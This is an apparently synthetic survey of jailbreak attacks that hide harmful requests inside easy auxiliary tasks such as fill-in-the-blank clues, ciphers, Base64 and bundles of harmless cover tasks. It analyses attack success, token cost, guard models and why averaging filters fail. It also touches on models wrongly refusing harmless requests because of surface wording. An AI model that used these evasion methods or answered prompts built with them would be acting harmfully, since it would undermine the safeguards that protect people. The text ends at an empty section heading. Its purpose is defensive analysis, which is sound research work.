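# Easy auxiliary tasks in jailbreak attacks, and the token cost of each success

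## Jailbreaks, safeguards and tokens

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to withhold. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with weapons, malware and other serious harms, and the larger companies also run separate filters around the model. Attackers look for inputs that get past both. Some attacks add an *auxiliary task* to the prompt, which is a harmless task such as filling a gap in a sentence or looking up an item in a list. The attacker puts the *target request*, the harmful request they want answered, inside that task or after it.

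Papers on jailbreaks mostly report one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of target requests for which a judge counts the attack as a success. The judge is a person or model that evaluates each response. ASR does not measure the cost of the successes, which can differ greatly between two attacks with the same ASR. Cost is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that providers bill for.

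### Refusal training

The basic recipe, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe it, is to fine-tune a model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Developers mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary prompts and answers and train the model to imitate all of the answers. In the training objective that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, the loss on a single example is

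$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens to imitate, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the $k$-th token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over the ordinary examples and the refusals together. The formula has no term for harm and treats a refusal the same way as a soup recipe, so the model has to learn from the examples which prompts to refuse. The same paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusal pairs about 5% of the data was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

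Most developers go further. *RISA* (2026) traces the history from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that first learned from written demonstrations. People then ranked its outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to make the model produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Later work added a stage in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, then trains on the revisions.

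Models learn to refuse partly on the basis of wording. Xue and colleagues use the term *refusal triggers* for the linguistic cues in the training data that set off a refusal, including harmless cues that appeared near harmful ones. A model may therefore refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) likewise warns that current methods can leave models relying on shallow cues instead of differences in meaning. Both papers study harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. A natural inference from their findings is that a harmful request may get through if it lacks these cues, which is the error an attacker wants.

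A better training method may not remove the problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected by developers with small edits. No method met all three goals. The models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for flagship models.

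### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. An input guard can block a prompt before the main model answers, but it has to predict harm from the prompt alone. An output guard can stop a response before it reaches the user, but if it reads only the response, it may lack the question needed to interpret it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built "exchange classifiers", which judge the output together with the conversation that led to it, to counter obfuscation. Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute, so they arranged the checks in a cascade in which only flagged content goes to the large classifier. They also used probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) rather than the text.

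FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that tests commercial models, recommends combining several such layers. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues advise developers to also monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may show signs of compliance even when the visible answer is in code or another language. They treat text filters as only one component, because obfuscation and indirect phrasing often get past them.

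These layers exist only where a provider hosts the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any guard. Published attack success rates for hosted and downloaded models are therefore not directly comparable, because the rate for a hosted model usually measures refusal training and guards together, while the rate for a downloaded model may measure refusal training alone.

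Guards also block legitimate requests by mistake, and providers tune them with paying customers in mind. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than its predecessor. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether harmful requests also pass more easily.

### Tokens and what they cost

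Providers count input and output tokens separately. Input tokens are what the user sends, including any earlier conversation sent with the new message. Output tokens are what the model generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before or between the visible parts of the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company's API hides these tokens but bills them as output. OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, also counts them as output, according to its documentation page *Reasoning Tokens*.

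The OpenAI guide reports the token usage for one call, which had 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 were hidden reasoning and 162 were the visible answer. GPT-6.2 Astra currently costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* from the German hardware site Hardwareluxx. At those rates the call would cost about 4.8 cents, and the reasoning would account for about 85% of that. Estimating the cost of an attack from the prompt and the visible reply can therefore miss most of it. The guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A call that hits its token limit can cost money without returning any visible text.

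Output tokens cost more than input tokens for almost every model. The ratio is five to one for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same ratio for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The usual technical explanation is that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the network for each. But the ratios in OpenAI's *Pricing* in September 2026 ranged from one to one for the old davinci-002 to eight to one for GPT-5, so commercial choices evidently affect the ratio too.

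If a call begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse stored intermediate results and charge a fraction of the normal input price. Anthropic lists fractions from 0.025 to 0.1, depending on the model. When a procedure sends one long passage many times with small changes, its token count will then overstate its cost in dollars.

Token counts also depend on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) points out that the same document can yield different counts on different models. Comparing two attacks by token count is therefore most reliable when both ran against the same model.

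### How attacks search, and what carries the request

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most useful overview of the field for this report. They built a system that turns jailbreak papers into working code, used it to reproduce 30 attacks, and labelled each attack on two independent dimensions.

One label describes the search, meaning how an attack arrives at its prompt. *Single-pass* attacks construct one prompt and send it. *Sampling* attacks generate many independent variants and keep whichever works. *Stateful* attacks adapt between tries using their own records, such as a list of strategies to cycle through, but ignore the model's responses. *Victim-in-the-loop* attacks query the target model repeatedly and refine the prompt based on its responses.

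The other label describes the carrier, the form in which the request reaches the model. *Linguistic reframing* rewords the request in plain language. A *contextual wrapper* puts it in a story, a role or a document to analyse. A *formal wrapper* expresses it as code, a database query, an equation or another structured format. *Obfuscation and reconstruction* hides part of it and leaves the model to recover what is missing. *Multi-strategy* covers attacks that select from several of these forms or combine them.

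Counting the labels that Fang and colleagues assigned gives this picture:

| Carrier | Single-pass | Sampling | Stateful | Victim-in-the-loop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic reframing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Contextual wrapper | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Formal wrapper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Obfuscation and reconstruction | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Multi-strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 16 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

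Most auxiliary-task attacks belong in the rows for formal wrappers and obfuscation, where the model has to complete a piece of structured work or recover a hidden word on the way to the target request. Both variants of SATA ("simple assistive task") are labeled obfuscation. Of the 14 attacks in the two rows, ten are single-pass and none uses feedback from the model. This makes sense because an attacker with a fixed way of packing a request into a task has little left to search for, and can roughly predict how many tokens a run will use. In a victim-in-the-loop attack, that number depends on how long the model keeps refusing.

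The match is approximate, because Fang and colleagues have no label for auxiliary tasks as such, and some contextual wrappers also give the model a task, such as analysing a report. The 30 attacks come only from papers that reported results on one of two public benchmarks, so the counts are weak evidence of which attacks people use in practice.

Single-pass does not always mean a single call to the model, either. Three of the 16 single-pass attacks run over several turns of conversation, and the definition allows calls to helper models while the attack builds its prompt. Counting cost therefore requires two words. A *query* is one call to the model under attack. An *attempt* is one complete run of an attack on one target request, and it may contain many queries. Fang and colleagues traced a sampling attack that rewords a request and resends it until something works, up to a limit of 20. In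 the original authors' code, two of three test requests succeeded at the first wording and the remaining one failed after all 20. That is three attempts and 22 queries, and the one failure used up 20 of them. (Fang and colleagues themselves often write "query" for a request in the benchmark, so their "tokens per query" can cover several calls to the model.)

### Why cost matters alongside success

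If an attack works on average once in a thousand tries, and the tries are independent, it takes a thousand tries on average to succeed, and there is a 37% chance that the first thousand all fail. At 4.8 cents per try, the cost of the call above, each success costs about $48 on average, compared with 4.8 cents for an attack that works every time.

Forty-eight dollars will not deter a determined person who wants one answer, but the cost matters more for a project that needs a hundred answers, which would pay $4,800 instead of less than $5. Each refused attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice the account and close it, and the attacker has to recognise the one real answer among hundreds of refusals and evasions.

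Fang and colleagues accept that attack success rate alone cannot rank attacks with very different budgets, and plot it against token use. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that works on most requests in a domain of harm, cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

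A rate of one in a thousand can also describe two different weaknesses. The attack may have a tiny chance of working on every request, in which case an attacker with enough time and money will eventually get an answer to any of them. Or it may work reliably on one request in a thousand and never on the others, in which case repeating it doesn't help. Both can produce the same ASR when each request is tried only once, so an evaluator has to run the same requests several times and check which ones succeed.

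## What an auxiliary task does, and why it has to be easy

One way to add an auxiliary task to the harmless question "Who invented the umbrella?" is to replace the last word with a blank and give a clue, such as "a folding canopy that keeps off the rain". The model then has to work out the missing word before it can answer. A filter that searches the prompt for "umbrella" will find nothing, but almost any current model will fill in the blank correctly.

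### Carriers and covers

In this example the task is a *carrier*, meaning that the model must solve it to recover the request. Without the clue, "Who invented the ____?" could be about anything. A *cover* merely accompanies the request. Someone who asks a model to put five fruits in alphabetical order, translate "good morning" into French and say who invented the umbrella has added two covers, and deleting both leaves the question intact. (This is narrower than the sense in which Fang and colleagues use "carrier", which also takes in covers and role-play.)

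A cover can work even when none of the harmful request's words are hidden. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested "distractor" prompts, which contain many random requests in a row. With these prompts, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 44% of 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to 47%, compared with 3% and 0% when asked directly. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) studies a more general form, in which a bundle of auxiliary tasks accompanies a target.

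A task's role can also change. If the prompt gives away the answer to the clue, the clue no longer conveys any information and serves only as cover.

### Role-play, persuasion and splitting

Role-play assigns the model a character or a scene, such as a shopkeeper telling an apprentice the name of the umbrella's inventor. Persuasion gives the model a reason to answer, such as a school project. In both, the request stays readable and the model has nothing to solve.

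Splitting spreads a request over several messages so that each looks harmless by itself. Because it concerns how the request is delivered, an attacker can combine it with an auxiliary task. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested this combination using prompts in which harmless words stood in for harmful ones, with each prompt sent both whole and in pieces. The whole prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%.

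A model can resist one of these techniques and fail against another. Claude v1.3 gave no on-topic answers under any role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and it refused even a harmless control question under role-play. But it answered 38% of the harmful requests when the exchange was in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

There is some evidence of a difference inside the model too. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) probed the model's activations for a representation of harm. The harm stayed detectable under role-play and changes of tense, but the signal collapsed under heavy encodings that the model could not decode. The experiment was exploratory, and its results for individual techniques were not comparable across models. If the pattern holds, a model given a role-play prompt represents the harm and may answer anyway, while a model given an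 encoding it can't decode neither represents the harm nor can answer the request. A carrier therefore helps an attacker only if the model can decode it.

### The argument, and the evidence for each step

The case for why these attacks can work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety training covers fewer forms of text than the model can understand.
2. The model solves the auxiliary task reliably.
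3. The model's decision to refuse depends partly on surface form.
4. So the model may answer a request inside the task that it would refuse if asked directly.

Wei and colleagues call the gap in the first premise *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They describe a second failure, *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An auxiliary task can exploit both failures by putting the request in an unusual form and asking for harmless work that training penalises the model for refusing.

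Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they could confirm this explanation only indirectly. Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) tested it more directly in *Harmful Prompt Laundering*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse attack prompts written in one encoding, then tested the model on that encoding and on others. After one pass through the training data, the attack's success rate with the trained encoding fell from 76% to 13%. The training transferred only weakly to an emoji encoding the model had not seen in training, where the success rate fell from 69% to 56%.

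A second pass of training brought the attack's success rate below 1% for every encoding, but the model then accepted fewer than 2% of harmless prompts built on similar keywords, down from 93% before training. It had apparently learned to refuse prompts because of their style rather than their harmfulness. The training pairs that Joo and colleagues describe all end in a refusal. Developers normally mix refusals with ordinary answers, so their training might cause a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts.

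*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to combinations of techniques. It hypothesizes that techniques a model can resist one at a time may succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the model's safety training.

How reliably a model solves a task depends heavily on the task. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with harmless sentences in ten encodings. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together recovered about 45% of the sentences in common encodings, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in ones absent from the cryptographic literature. When the researchers replaced the sentences with random characters, recovery dropped by an average of 22.75%, so the models were evidently guessing at what would make sense as well as applying the decoding rule.

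A carrier is easier than it looks when the model can guess the hidden word from the surrounding text. For example, a model can fill the blank in "Take your ____, it's going to rain" without a clue. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) study attacks that embed a decoding task or riddle in the prompt. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of decoding from that of the surrounding text, and suggest replacing the encoded word with a random string as a check. If an attack succeeds about as often after that change, the model was not relying on the task to recover the request.

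**Surface form.** Joo and colleagues measured how likely the first token of a model's reply was to be a typical refusal ("Sorry") or a typical acceptance ("Sure"). As they masked more of the sensitive words in a prompt, refusal tokens generally became less likely and acceptance tokens more likely. They also rewrote harmful requests to remove the harmful intent while keeping words such as "bomb". Some models still refused some of these requests, but accepted nearly all rewritten requests without such words. This agrees with the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues describe.

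The form of the *answer* also matters. GPT-4 answered 9% of the harmful requests when only the request was in Base64, and 34% when it also had to reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on the text it has already begun to write.

### The model can recover the request and still refuse

One objection to the argument is that a model able to decode a hidden request can also recognize that it is harmful, and this is usually true. Handa and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 harmful requests in Base64. It decoded all of them but gave a harmful answer to only 10%. With a word-substitution scheme of the researchers' own, it decoded 98% and gave a harmful answer to 40%.

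Decoding was almost perfect in both cases, so it cannot explain a fourfold difference in success. Handa and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily developers can add well-known encodings to safety training, an explanation that supports the first premise. But GPT-4o also gave no harmful answer to 60% of the requests in the unfamiliar scheme, so solving the task was often not enough for the attack to succeed.

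Recognising harm also doesn't guarantee a refusal. The research that *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews treats the two as separate steps in the model. One study from 2025 found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal without reversing the model's judgment that the request is harmful. Another, by Qin and colleagues, found that models in role-play can comply even while their reasoning acknowledges the risk. These findings aren't specific to auxiliary tasks, but they show that a recovered request has to pass through at least two more steps before the model refuses it, and either can fail.

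The objection therefore reduces the success of these attacks by an amount that varies with the model and the task. A defender needs to know that amount and cannot determine it from the overall success rate.

### Three factors in each success

A simple decomposition helps here. It is this reference's own and does not come from any of the papers:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{task solved}) \times P(\text{not refused} \mid \text{solved}) \times P(\text{on target} \mid \text{solved, not refused})$$

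The vertical bar means "given that". "Solved" means the model has recovered enough to identify the request. "On target" means its answer addresses that request. A model may complete the task without refusing and still answer something else.

Suppose the model answers 60% of the requests it recovers and refuses the rest, and 80% of its answers are on target. If it solves the auxiliary task 95% of the time, the attack succeeds about 46% of the time (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8). If it solves the task only half the time, the attack's success rate falls to 24%.

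In this example, a harder task could not make up for its lower solve rate, even if it reduced refusals by hiding the request better. If the model solved the task half the time, the middle factor would have to rise from 0.6 to 1.14 to bring the attack's success rate back to 46%, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The basic reason an auxiliary task has to be easy is that the whole attack cannot succeed more often than the model solves the task.

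How easy the task should be depends on how often the model refuses requests it can read. If it refuses nearly all of them, an easy task with a middle factor of only 0.1 gives a success rate of 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8%. A task that the model solves only half the time, but that raises the middle factor to 0.6, would triple that to 24%.

**Failures of different kinds.** Two models can resist the same attack for different reasons. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear cases, in which the model misunderstood the prompt or its reply was off topic. The results for Base64 were:

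| Model | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the prompts, and it failed on a harmless control question too, so its much lower attack success rate does not show that it is safer. An evaluator who records only successes will mistake this inability for caution, and may not expect the attack to work on a successor that can read the prompts.

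Gibbs and colleagues came close to measuring the factors separately. They labelled 382 cases from eight models by hand for whether the attack worked and whether the model understood the question. For prompts sent whole, the attack worked 21.0% of the time overall and 28.7% of the time when the model understood the question. The rate of understanding ranged from 25% for GPT-3.5 to 93.5% for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

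In some of these prompts the model also had to write its answer in a simple letter-shift cipher. The share understood in this table is the overall success rate divided by the success rate among understood prompts, which assumes that the model understood the question whenever the attack worked:

| Form of the answer | Understood (implied) | Success when understood | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
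| Plain text | 95% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 52% | 38.6% | 20.2% |

The cipher made the attack much more effective on prompts the model understood, but nearly halved the number of prompts the model understood. The two effects cancelled out, so someone looking only at overall success would conclude that the cipher made no difference.

The labels are imperfect. Gibbs and colleagues counted every refusal as understanding, even if the model refused only because the text looked strange. They also counted any evident attempt to answer as a success, even if the output was harmless, so the labels don't separate the last two factors. They ran each prompt only once.

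A model can solve the auxiliary task well enough to give a harmful answer without decoding the request perfectly. In one scheme that Handa and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded only 8% of the requests but gave a harmful answer to 66%. The researchers read some responses by hand and found that models often decoded part of a sentence and inferred the rest. A task can therefore be dangerous even when a strict decoding score makes it look too hard for the model.

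### Too little hiding and too much

Hiding more of a prompt pushes the first two factors in opposite directions. Joo and colleagues report that a model is likely to refuse a prompt that hides too little and may not understand one that hides too much. The balance differs between models. In their tests, encoding the sensitive words made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B but little for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen almost never refused even when nothing was masked, so hiding words could do little to reduce its refusals.

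On a model like that, a hard task makes the attack less likely to succeed. The prompts that Handa and colleagues used also contained a sentence nudging the model towards an answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, that sentence alone succeeded 66% of the time. Seven of the nine encodings they tried on this model succeeded less often, and the model decoded each of those seven at most 2% of the time.

Berezin and colleagues wrote each task at three levels of difficulty: with no hint, with a partial hint, and with the answer printed in the prompt. The table gives average success over ten kinds of task for one request, about counterfeit money, without third-person framing.

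| Model | No hint | Partial hint | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 46% | 51% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 2% | 22% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43% | 44% | 88% |

Berezin and colleagues conclude that the best difficulty depends on the model. Weaker models such as Mistral-Nemo fail to decode the hard versions, while GPT-4o more readily flags the transparent ones.

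That reading is plausible, but the right-hand column combines two changes, because printing the answer removes both the work and the concealment. The task no longer hides the word and serves only as a cover for the request. Every model had refused the plain request in all 100 runs. When the same word was visible beside a decoding exercise, Mistral-Nemo answered 88% of the time. It didn't have to solve anything, so this figure reflects how weakly it refuses when the request comes with a cover, or with the rest of the prompt's wording.

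Comparing no hint with a partial hint is a cleaner test of difficulty, because the word stays hidden in both. Phi 3.5 Mini, which had the most to gain from help, went from 2% to 22%, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral-Nemo barely changed. Gemma's 10% comes entirely from one of the ten tasks, which shows how noisy the averages are. The averages also vary with the request. For a request about pirating a film, GPT-4o's rates were 34%, 43% and 39%, so giving away the answer was no longer the least effective option.

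Models that reason before answering show a similar limit. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) applied several ciphers to one request and found that success levelled off and then fell as more ciphers were added. Success rose by as much as 10 to 20% when the researchers changed the prompt's layout to make decoding easier. This is fairly direct evidence that failure to solve the decoding task had been limiting the attack's success.

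Guard models create the same tension. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, against Claude models and Anthropic's deployed classifier for biological harm. They measured how often each jailbreak got past the classifier and how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary test questions in the same form. The model lost about a third of its accuracy with complex ciphers that got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past it.

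The exception was an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a passage of text to place before the question. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the passage misleads the classifier but leaves the question unaltered, so the model can ignore the passage. If so, the trade-off applies to attacks that make the model work to recover the request, and defenders cannot count on it against every kind of jailbreak.

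Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more input tokens tended to reduce the model's accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The pattern also held among the jailbreaks without ciphers. A cover does not keep the model from reading the request, but a long one may still make the answer worse.

### What happens as models grow more capable

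More capable models can solve more tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that their jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. In the transcripts they read from three models, decoding success was closely correlated with accuracy, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The remaining loss was larger on questions that need reasoning than on those that need recall.

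They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best, so the figures reflect what a fairly skilled attacker could achieve. They measured how well a model can work through a jailbreak, not how often it would refuse. In terms of the decomposition, they found that P(task solved) is rising and that the answers an attacker does get are improving.

Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that bigger models would be open to a wider range of attacks, because they understand more forms of text and nothing guarantees that safety training keeps up. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A safety filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. Handa and colleagues found a case that fits the prediction. Of the four models they tested, only GPT-4o could decode text that had been encoded twice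 in succession, and the attack success rate against it rose from 40% with one layer of encoding to 78% with two.

Recognition can also improve, and tests with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, show both changes. In Wei and colleagues' tests, 62% of GPT-4's responses were unclear and 16% were on-topic answers, or about 42% of the clear responses. A year later, GPT-4o decoded 98% of Handa and colleagues' ROT13 requests and gave harmful answers to 24%, about a quarter of those it decoded. GPT-4o was far better at reading the cipher but apparently more likely to refuse what it read, so overall success rose only a little. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different requests, prompts and judges.

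Size alone does not determine which effect is stronger. In Berezin and colleagues' table, Llama 3.2 3B resisted much better than the far larger but slightly older Llama 3.1 70B. Failure to understand the prompt cannot fully explain this, because attacks on the small model succeeded only 7% of the time even when the prompt contained the answer and left nothing to decode. Berezin and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to its safety training.

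*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* preregistered the more hopeful prediction that models steadily lose their blind spot for encoded harm as they get bigger, but a test at three model sizes refuted it. However, Timm and colleagues tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that greater capability has not made hosted models easier to break in general. Guards may explain that result as much as better recognition by the models does.

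## What a filter sees when tasks are combined

A cover leaves the target request readable, so a filter can find every harmful word in the prompt. Whether it blocks the prompt depends on how it weighs the harmful part against the harmless ones. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, by Fengwei Tian and Ravi Tandon of the University of Arizona, models this weighing mathematically.

The model starts from a fixed collection of tasks. Each task $i$ has an estimated probability $e_i$ of being judged harmful, which is close to 0 for translating a paragraph and close to 1 for a request for help with fraud. A *bundle* is the set of $k$ tasks that go into one prompt, including the target request. The bundle's score is the average

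$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bundle}} e_i$$

and a filter accepts the bundle if $r$ is at or below a threshold.

### Averaging and taking the maximum

Suppose someone picks one task at random as their real aim, then picks the other $k-1$ at random to go with it. An observer who sees only the bundle of $k$ tasks can't tell which was picked first, so each has a probability of $1/k$ of being the real aim. The probability that the real aim is harmful is then the average of the $e_i$.

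An attacker doesn't pick covers at random, and Tian and Tandon acknowledge that the attacker may follow another rule. But the average would be the wrong score for a provider even if the assumption held. It gives the probability that one task drawn from the bundle is harmful, while the provider needs to know whether *any* of them is, because the model may answer them all. If the tasks' harmfulness is independent, that probability is

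$$P(\text{at least one harmful}) = 1 - \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{bundle}} (1 - e_i)$$

This is never lower than the largest $e_i$, and adding harmless tasks cannot reduce it.

Take a target request with $e = 0.9$, harmless tasks with $e = 0.02$ each, and a threshold of 0.2:

| Tasks in the bundle | Average | Maximum | At least one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.9 | 0.902 |
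| 3 | 0.313 | 0.9 | 0.904 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.9 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.9 | 0.908 |

With five tasks, the averaging filter accepts the bundle, although the target request is the same as in the first row. A filter that scores each part separately and takes the maximum still gives 0.9 and blocks it. Lowering the threshold on the average only raises the number of covers needed, from 4 to 10 at a threshold of 0.1 and to 29 at 0.05. A defender who can score the parts separately should therefore not average them.

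### What the proofs establish

Tian and Tandon call hiding perfect when a bundle's average equals the average over the whole collection, because the bundle then gives no information about whether the real aim is harmful. A bundle of every task always meets this condition. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a bundle within a given size limit also meets it, so no known method solves every case quickly as the collection grows. The proof converts a well-known hard problem, choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total, into a choice of tasks.

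This difficulty gives defenders little protection because it comes from requiring exact equality, and a threshold filter only requires the average to be low enough. Tian and Tandon prove that the smallest bundle meeting that looser condition is easy to find whenever one exists.

The attacker is limited because every cover task competes with the target request for the model's attention. In a bundle of $k$ tasks, the target's share is $1/k$, a rough measure of how prominent the request remains. With five tasks, that share is one fifth. In the worked case, the average score is $0.02 + 0.88/k$, so it falls only as the target's share does.

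Writing the combined tasks as a prompt can weaken the original request further. For example, a question about who invented the umbrella could become a request for a short history of rainwear. The new prompt may look less suspicious to a filter, but a good answer to it doesn't have to name the inventor. Tian and Tandon therefore treat concealment and *target preservation*, the extent to which the original request survives, as separate requirements.

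### The experiment

Tian and Tandon took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and 50 harmless language tasks such as translation and information extraction. For each request, they drew 20 bundles at each size from two to six tasks. A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote each bundle as a single query, which gave 10,000 queries. They sent all of these to open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with no filter in between, and a classifier judged the responses. They also sent each original request once.

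Qwen3-4B answered three of the 100 requests when asked directly. It answered 86 at least once with one harmless task added, and 96 with bundles of up to six tasks. Mistral 7B went from 60 to 99. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is the same size as Qwen3-4B but was trained differently after pretraining, went from none to 35 with one added task and to 73 with up to five. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models reached 99 and 97, so within this small range training mattered more than size.

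The rise from 3 to 86 overstates the effect of adding a task, because another model also rewrote each request, and each request got 20 tries instead of one. If all requests were equally easy and the tries independent, a success rate of about 9% per try would produce 86% overall. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on similarly mismatched comparisons. A better baseline would be 20 rewritten versions of each request with no task added. Tian and Tandon point out that the number of tries grows with the bundle size, but they did not run that baseline.

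The averaging model explains the results poorly. The $e_i$ came from a single guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which gave the harmful requests an average of 0.974 and the harmless tasks 0.006. With values this extreme, the average for a bundle is close to $1/k$ and depends on little besides the number of tasks. Adding one task lowered it only to about 0.49, yet for Qwen3-4B most of the gain came at that step. To match a reference mix of 10% harmful and 90% harmless tasks, the average would have to fall to 0.103. That would take a median of about 9.7 tasks, counting fractions of a task, and no bundle in the experiment had that many.

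Wording affected the success rate even when the bundle score could not change. When the smaller Qwen3-14B wrote up the same bundles, success against Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was 57% instead of 73%. The experiment is decent evidence that covers and rewording together can get past the refusal training of small open models. It did not test whether they get past a filter, and it provides little evidence about hosted models, which usually have guards and stronger refusal training.

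### Do larger bundles spoil the answer?

A second judge, a small open model called Flow-Judge, rated how fully each response carried out the original request. Tian and Tandon rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) and averaged them over all responses, including refusals:

| Model | Direct request | Two tasks | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
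| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.112 |

As bundles grew, preservation fell for the first four models and showed no consistent trend for the other two. The decline could mean that the models refused more often or gave less complete answers. As Tian and Tandon note, it doesn't show that the *successful* answers got worse.

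The column for direct requests is hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had no successes on direct requests, yet its responses to them averaged 0.098, higher than its average at any bundle size. Flow-Judge evidently gave some credit to responses that the other judge counted as failures. Comparing the two-task and six-task columns is more reliable, because both use rewritten queries and the same number of tries.

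### Dilution in real guard models

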